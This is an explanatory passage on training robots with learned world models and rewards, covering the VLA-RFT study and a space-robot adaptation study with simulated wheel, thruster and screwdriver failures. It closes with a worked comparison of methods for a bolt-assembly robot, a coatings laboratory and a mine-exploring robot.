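Robots can be trained in the same order as language models. *VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained a world model on robot recordings to predict camera images, then used it as a simulator for reward training. The reward was higher when the predicted images looked more like those from a successful demonstration. After fewer than 400 steps of this training, the robot outperformed a strong imitation learner trained for 150,000 steps. However, the 400 steps exclude the pretraining of the robot's policy and the world model, and the tests used a simulated benchmark.

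Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, reverse the order. A simulator can compute exactly how much lunar soil a robot has dug up, but a robot on the Moon would struggle to measure it, so the task passes the second test only before launch. The robots learn the reward in simulation and keep it fixed. After deployment, they relearn only the dynamics, which change when hardware breaks.

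The robots use a Dreamer agent, which trains in simulation for 20 million steps under varied gravity, friction and disturbances, and learns to predict the reward from its latent state. After deployment, the researchers freeze the reward predictor and the parts that convert observations to and from latent states. The agent updates only its memory and its predictions of what comes next, then retrains its policy in imagination using the frozen reward predictor.

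The researchers tested this on three simulated failures. A rover's front-right wheel locked, a spacecraft lost three of its twelve thrusters, and the screwdriver on an assembly arm bent by 15 degrees. Each robot had 60 minutes to adapt. Without adaptation, the original policies failed at all three tasks. The agents without new rewards recovered quickly at first but then became erratic and lost some of their gains, especially in the spacecraft and assembly tasks. Agents that still received the true reward always did better, and they performed nearly as well as agents retrained from scratch.

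The decline probably happened because relearning the dynamics changed the contents of the agent's memory, which the reward predictor takes as input, while the predictor itself stayed frozen. A predictor that once gave a high reward to a tightened bolt may later give the same reward to something else. Stopping early or limiting how far the memory can change might help. The training also needs more power than computers built for space can supply, and nobody has yet tried the method on a physical robot.

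### Choosing a method for three tasks

The four tests can guide the choice between reward-free learning and learning from a reward for a factory robot that always tightens the same bolt, a laboratory robot that develops coatings for changing customers, and a robot sent into an unmapped, abandoned mine.

| Test | Bolt assembly | Coatings laboratory | Abandoned mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | Yes, with the right sensors | Yes, for each aim | Only for basic skills |
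| Score available in training | Yes | Once someone sets the aim | Only in simulation |
| Unchanging goal | Yes | No | No |
| Cheap and safe trials | Yes, after practice in simulation | Partly | No |

The factory robot should learn from a reward. If each attempt takes 20 seconds, 10,000 attempts take about 56 hours, though practice in simulation can shorten this. The designer should put most of their effort into the reward. A crooked bolt can resist turning as strongly as a tight one, so the reward should depend on both resistance and how deep the bolt sits to catch this error. If the screwdriver later bends, the factory's sensors can still supply the true reward, and the space-robot results suggest that the robot should use it while it adapts.

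The laboratory robot should explore broadly first. One customer may want a hard coating and the next a transparent one, but for both the robot needs to know how ingredients, temperature and drying time affect the result. It should therefore vary the recipes widely and measure transparency even when nobody has asked for it, because it can't score old samples for a property it never recorded. Once the laboratory has a specific aim, the robot can plan with its model and use the reward to choose the remaining experiments. If the initial exploration takes 2,000 experiments and saves 400 on each aim, it reduces the total number of experiments when there are six or more aims. A laboratory that expects only two or three customers should start with their aims instead.

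The robot in the mine should combine both approaches. Walking over rubble and keeping enough battery to return are well-specified skills, so it should learn them from rewards in a simulator before it goes in. Nobody yet knows what it should look for inside, and rewarding it for distance covered could send it down a long, empty tunnel. Once inside, it should explore to reduce uncertainty about the mine's layout and condition, within safety limits set by people. It should send back what it finds so that engineers can choose the next goal, such as inspecting a cracked support. If it has enough battery to visit only 40 of 200 passages, even a rough guess about what the engineers will want should influence which ones it visits first.
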